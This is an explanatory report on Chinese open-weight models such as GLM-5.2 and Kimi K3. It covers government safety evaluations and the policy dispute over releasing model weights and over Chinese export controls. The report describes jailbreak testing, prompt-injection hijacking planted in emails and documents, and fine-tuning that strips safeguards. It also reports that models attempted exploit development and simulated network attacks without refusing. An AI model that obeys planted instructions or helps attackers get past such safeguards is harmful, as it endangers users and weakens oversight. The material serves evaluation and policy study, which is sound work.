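CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, but 26% is neither the share of questions the model refused nor the share of answers that were propaganda. An answer can repeat one official claim and dispute the rest. The objection that a rival government ran the tests is stronger here than for the hacking tests, because someone has to decide which questions to ask and which claims count as party talking points. The choice of questions affects the scores enough that CAISI, after expanding its set, warned readers not to compare these scores with those in its earlier report on DeepSeek. The gap between the Chinese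 and English scores is harder to dismiss, since both come from the same benchmark.

### GLM-5.2 in 2026

Later models were stronger. In July 2026 Concordia AI updated its monitoring platform, and the newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI dated its assessment 8 July. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release. It rated the model's general ability on par with GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability on par with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

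These comparisons use item response theory, a method from exam scoring. CAISI assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). It then estimates the values that best fit the results. For general ability, those results came from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method can compare models that were given different tests, but it reduces every kind of skill to one number.

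This time CAISI also tested safeguards, and the results depended heavily on how requests were presented. It sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first unaltered and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it refused none of them. Security researchers do the same work for good reasons, so a model that always refused it would be much less useful to them, but a criminal could get the same help by not stating a motive.

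In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave but didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the test can't show how much they would help somebody make a weapon.

CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent by planting instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI's software refined the attacks by trial and error, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Based on these results, CAISI called it potentially more robust than other Chinese open models against both hijacking and jailbreaks.

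The comparison with American safeguards isn't quite like for like. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran with their developers' separate filters switched on, as customers get them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as people who download them would, and warned that the companies' own services might give different results. This makes it a fair test of what a user can obtain, but a poor test of which company trained its model more carefully. As for national bias, Concordia AI, working from Beijing, also found that the GPT and Claude families resisted jailbreaks best.

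### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so outside test results were, unusually, available before the weights were due.

The full ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its assessment two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on this benchmark mean little.

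The second test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The testers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the share of steps completed overstates the share of the work done.

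Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had managed six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. Real networks would usually be harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate path to the goal.

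Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models had their system-level safeguards switched off for the comparison, which is the right way to measure what each model can do, because refusals would otherwise hide ability. But the 28.5 steps don't measure what an ordinary customer of an American company could get, since the public versions run with those safeguards on.

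### A shared test, and the effect of the host

Kimi K3 looks more cautious in *K2-Horizon*, the November 2026 paper from a university in Abu Dhabi. To check its own models, the university's team tested them and three others on the same 311 agent tasks in isolated computer environments. Some tasks began with a plainly malicious request. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page the model read contained the attack. The table shows the results as percentages. K2-Horizon is the team's largest model.

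| Result | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | K2-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request: refused fully | 194 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 58.2 |
| Malicious request: gave no usable help | 194 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| Hidden attack: refused fully | 40 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| Hidden attack: gave no usable help | 40 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Harmless task: completed | 57 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

A model can refuse 70% of malicious requests and still attempt every hacking task because the requests in the first two rows state their harmful purpose, while exploit development looks like ordinary technical work. The team saw the same pattern in its own model, which recognised danger more from the wording of a request than from the actions involved. The team also reports that all four models were comparably bad at refusing to run malicious code.

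The results for the hidden attacks are harder to reconcile with CAISI's findings. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's simulated office, but in this test it gave usable help in 45% of cases. The attacks and environments differed, and 40 tasks is a small sample, but "resistant to hijacking" is clearly too strong a description of GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2 led Kimi K3 on direct requests by four tasks out of 194, with one attempt at each, so the two are effectively level. The team that ran the tests develops a competing model, but bias in its favour is unlikely because that model had the lowest refusal rates in the table. The team did not test any closed American model for comparison, and it left out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It expects its scores to make the models look safer than they are, because most of the attacks followed a fixed script.

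Results for a single model can also change with the company that runs it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, to Kimi K3 on another company's servers, with neither. Because all three conditions changed together, a difference between the two set-ups can't be attributed to the host alone. Any report of Kimi K3's refusal rate should therefore state the host, the filter and the reasoning mode.

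## The dispute over China's open releases and global risk

Moonshot put Kimi K3's full weights online on 27 July 2026, four days after British and American government testers reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Chinese officials could have blocked the release but did not. People have argued since early 2025 about whether releases like this make the world more dangerous, and critics cite different dangers.

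### Why the companies release their weights

Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview that DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous through an open model and then earn money from paid access. Li added that trust was another reason for openness, because Americans would not buy a closed online service (an API) from a Chinese company. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, quotes the interview.

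A shortage of chips is another reason Chinese companies release their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of the computing power of the United States. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the Stanford researcher Webster (2026) points out that a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it releases the weights, others can run the model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can also use the weights to tune their hardware to the model, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

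Alibaba needs this help less because it is China's largest cloud provider. It hopes that people who build on Qwen will rent its computers, but it can also sell access to closed models, and it has switched between the two approaches. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 and the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed in 2026, then released the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 models while seeking a share of the revenue from companies that host them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese companies could therefore stop releasing their best models for commercial reasons, without a government order.

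### Support from Beijing and Washington

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promotes open-source AI and "equal rights to develop and use AI". The government contrasts this openness with American export controls and closed models. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan also encourages universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers.

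The companies seem to have chosen openness before the state did. Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the government has mostly helped open models by creating favourable conditions rather than subsidising developers. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, similarly writes in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* that the companies wanted to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly, and that the government then adopted a strategy that was already working.

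Also in July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treats open-weight models as a strategic asset while calling for stronger export controls against China. American policy debate had previously focused on the risks of open models. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. Meinhardt and colleagues think the Chinese releases probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of openness in order to compete.

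### Access, misuse and dependence

Chinese officials and academics defend open weights as a way to share AI with countries that cannot build their own. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. China promotes the Shanghai-based body as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that a country relying on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose access at any time. A ministry or bank that has the weights can run the model offline and test it on confidential data.

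The argument about inspection has some support, because outside testers have run Chinese models on their own computers, without the developers' filters and without asking permission. But the training data usually stays private, and finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies already in use. Zhang also expects that, in return for access, countries that take the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it".

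Critics worried about misuse point out that a released model cannot be recalled. Meinhardt and colleagues see some evidence that Chinese developers pay less attention to safety than American ones, and warn that gaps in Chinese safety work may affect other countries. They rely on tests of DeepSeek's models, and their brief does not try to assess the risks of open models in depth. They conclude that foreign governments probably need to engage with Chinese labs and regulators.

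Some Chinese scholars share the worry. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University told a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026 that neither developers nor regulators can trace the weights once people modify them and pass them on. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, wants a list of models that companies would be barred from releasing, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read strictly, the criterion on vulnerabilities would probably cover most good coding models, because looking for flaws is part of ordinary programming.

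A third group worries mainly about the United States losing influence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes two cycles that strengthen China. In the digital cycle, cheap open models attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. In the physical cycle, Chinese factories and robots use the models and generate data that companies can use to improve them. American export controls restrict the chips that matter for the first cycle but do little about the second.

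Low prices make the argument much stronger. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on an index of general ability. Luong warns that the United States could keep a narrow technical lead and still lose the world's users and the power to set technical standards. The physical cycle is weaker evidence against open release, because Chinese factories could use Chinese models even if nobody abroad had the weights.

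Lambert expects Chinese companies to shape research as well as products, because academics will build on the best models they can get. He quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that a startup in the firm's portfolio was using a Chinese open model. This is one investor's guess, and download counts and anecdotes don't show how much a business would suffer if it had to switch models.

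Open weights also make users less dependent on a model's developer, because a company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer disappears. Meinhardt and colleagues think dependence varies with who supplies the rest of the system, including the cloud service and the hardware. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own machines needs Alibaba mostly for new versions, while one that uses Alibaba's cloud depends on the company every day.

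The critics' remedies conflict. Those who fear lost influence want American companies to release strong open models too, but that would give criminals more models to choose from, and critics worried about misuse want fewer such releases from any country. By July 2026, according to Cheung and Wang, Washington was discussing labels showing where a model came from and a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. Such a ban might make American businesses less dependent on China, but criminals could still download the models.

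The United States also has no law for this purpose. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted weights that were already public, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Lambert doubts that any American government has the tools, incentives or culture to keep digital goods out entirely. He thinks regulators should plan for powerful models to be everywhere instead of relying on control over a few developers.

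### Whether a lag makes release safe

According to Webster, the consensus in Silicon Valley is that the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. Chinese experts have told him that this lag gives Beijing a kind of early warning. If a new level of ability brings unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first, and Chinese officials can then block the next open release or require specific protections.

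CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on general ability but only four months behind on hacking, where an early warning would be especially useful. Liang's estimate that China is two years behind refers to computing power; the gap in what Chinese companies' models can do is much smaller.

An early warning also helps only if the danger becomes visible in time. Anthropic's Mythos model had found old vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences, and later released a less capable version to the public. If a closed model causes no disaster in its first six months, its safeguards and restricted access may be the reason, and an equally capable open model would come without them. The delay does give defenders time to fix their software, but how much it helps depends on how quickly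 they work.

Webster adds that a capable model is only part of a threat. Mythos found vulnerabilities when skilled security researchers ran it with Anthropic's computing power, and a criminal who downloaded an equally capable model would have neither the skill nor the computing power. This is a good reason not to expect a catastrophe on the day of release, but it applies less to governments and large criminal groups, which may already have both.

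### Safeguards that users can remove

Asking Moonshot or Zhipu to add refusals can still be useful, even though users can train them away, because most people never work with the weights directly. Many use the developers' own apps and online services, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and the largest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Someone using a hosted model gets whatever refusals and filters the host has left in place. These can stop a person who asks for something dangerous on impulse, though probably not a skilled attacker who prepares for weeks.

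Some protections are also harder to undo than others. Developers can leave key information about biological and chemical weapons out of the training data, a method Webster lists alongside refusals. A user can train a model to stop refusing with a modest number of examples, but has to find the missing information before restoring it. Leaving out information works less well against hacking, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to fix software as to attack it.

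Several investigations have found that people can remove the political censorship from Chinese models fairly easily, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Most users won't bother, so the developer's choices still affect what they read. Users can also remove safety training, but a few people who do that may cause far more harm than a few who remove the censorship.

To learn how dangerous an open model could become, a developer therefore has to test it with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Removing them was hardly necessary to test Kimi K3 for hacking, since the government testers got it to attempt attacks without doing so.

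### What one more model adds

Arguments for continuing to release models often rest on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Even a dangerous model can add close to zero risk if people already have access to something about as useful to an attacker.

A senior engineer at Zhipu made this kind of argument to Cheung and Wang the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The engineer said that publishing the weights changes little because most people lack the computing power to use such models on a scale that would threaten China's national security. The engineer added that the United States is the only actor with enough computing power, and it already has stronger models.

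The engineer works for a company that benefits from open releases, and the argument covers only threats to China from a powerful state. A criminal attacking a small business doesn't need to run thousands of copies. Two desktop Macs were enough to run Kimi K2 Thinking, and anyone can rent larger machines.

Webster asks, more precisely, whether any attackers with the skill, computing power and motive to strike at China are held back only by the limits of today's open models. His answer is "Maybe and maybe not". The public tests can't settle this because they measure models rather than attackers, but they can show how much more capable a new model is than an earlier one. In the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17.

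Judging each release against the last one can miss a large cumulative gain in capability, because every new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release after Kimi K3 got three steps further than its predecessor, none would look alarming by comparison, but the fourth would reach step 29, about as far as the best American models got in that test.

The argument is more persuasive from a company than from a government. If Moonshot had held back Kimi K3, attackers could still have used GLM-5.2, and a rival might soon have released something as good. Beijing can restrain all Chinese developers at once, so its officials have to compare a world with all future Chinese releases to a world without them. They could adapt OpenAI's worst-case test for this, by training away the safeguards of both the new model and the best existing open models and measuring the difference.

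### China considers limits

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage open source and sharing. His next point was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some listeners took the remark about open source as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

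He expects officials to restrict open releases only when risks they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt restrictions, because China already monitors its internet so closely. A major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model could change officials' minds, partly because it would damage China's reputation. So could a demonstration that a model had helped someone design a pathogen. Even then, officials might require better safeguards rather than ban open releases.

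Cheung and Wang go further and argue that Beijing is converging on tiered rules. At the Supreme People's Court roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers file basic open-source technology with regulators, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle keep technology central to national security closed. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained similar ideas to the public. "Converging" was a strong word, because when Cheung and Wang wrote in August this was still a discussion among scholars and in state media.

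China's commerce ministry, however, had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report relayed in July by The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The talks included models that the companies had not yet released.

On 16 October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, but it exempts models that are already open and offers automatic licences for future open releases. It would also restrict exports of AI-assisted methods of finding vulnerabilities, and ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and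 PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, adds that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

The draft resembles Chen's tiers, since it bans some exports, restricts others and leaves most AI technology unrestricted. But it is much gentler on open models, because an automatic licence is a much weaker check than a security assessment. The size limit is also a crude measure of danger. None of the 2025 models comes near 2 trillion parameters, and MiniMax-M2 scored only five points below Kimi K2 Thinking on the Intelligence Index with less than a quarter of its parameters.

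The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on servers abroad. They would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. This distinction makes some sense for safety, because a developer can monitor and filter its own service. One of the ministry's stated reasons was the misuse of AI, including systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, but the draft also protects technology that China doesn't want competitors to have.

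Six days after the draft appeared, the state account Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account said AI companies could carry on their commercial efforts "as usual". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models.

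In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interpreted the proposal as Beijing showing that it could shut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. The ministry took comments until 15 November, with final rules to follow, and required exporters to register certain overseas technology transfers in the meantime. Even much stricter final rules would affect only later releases, because the weights of Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 are already on computers around the world.
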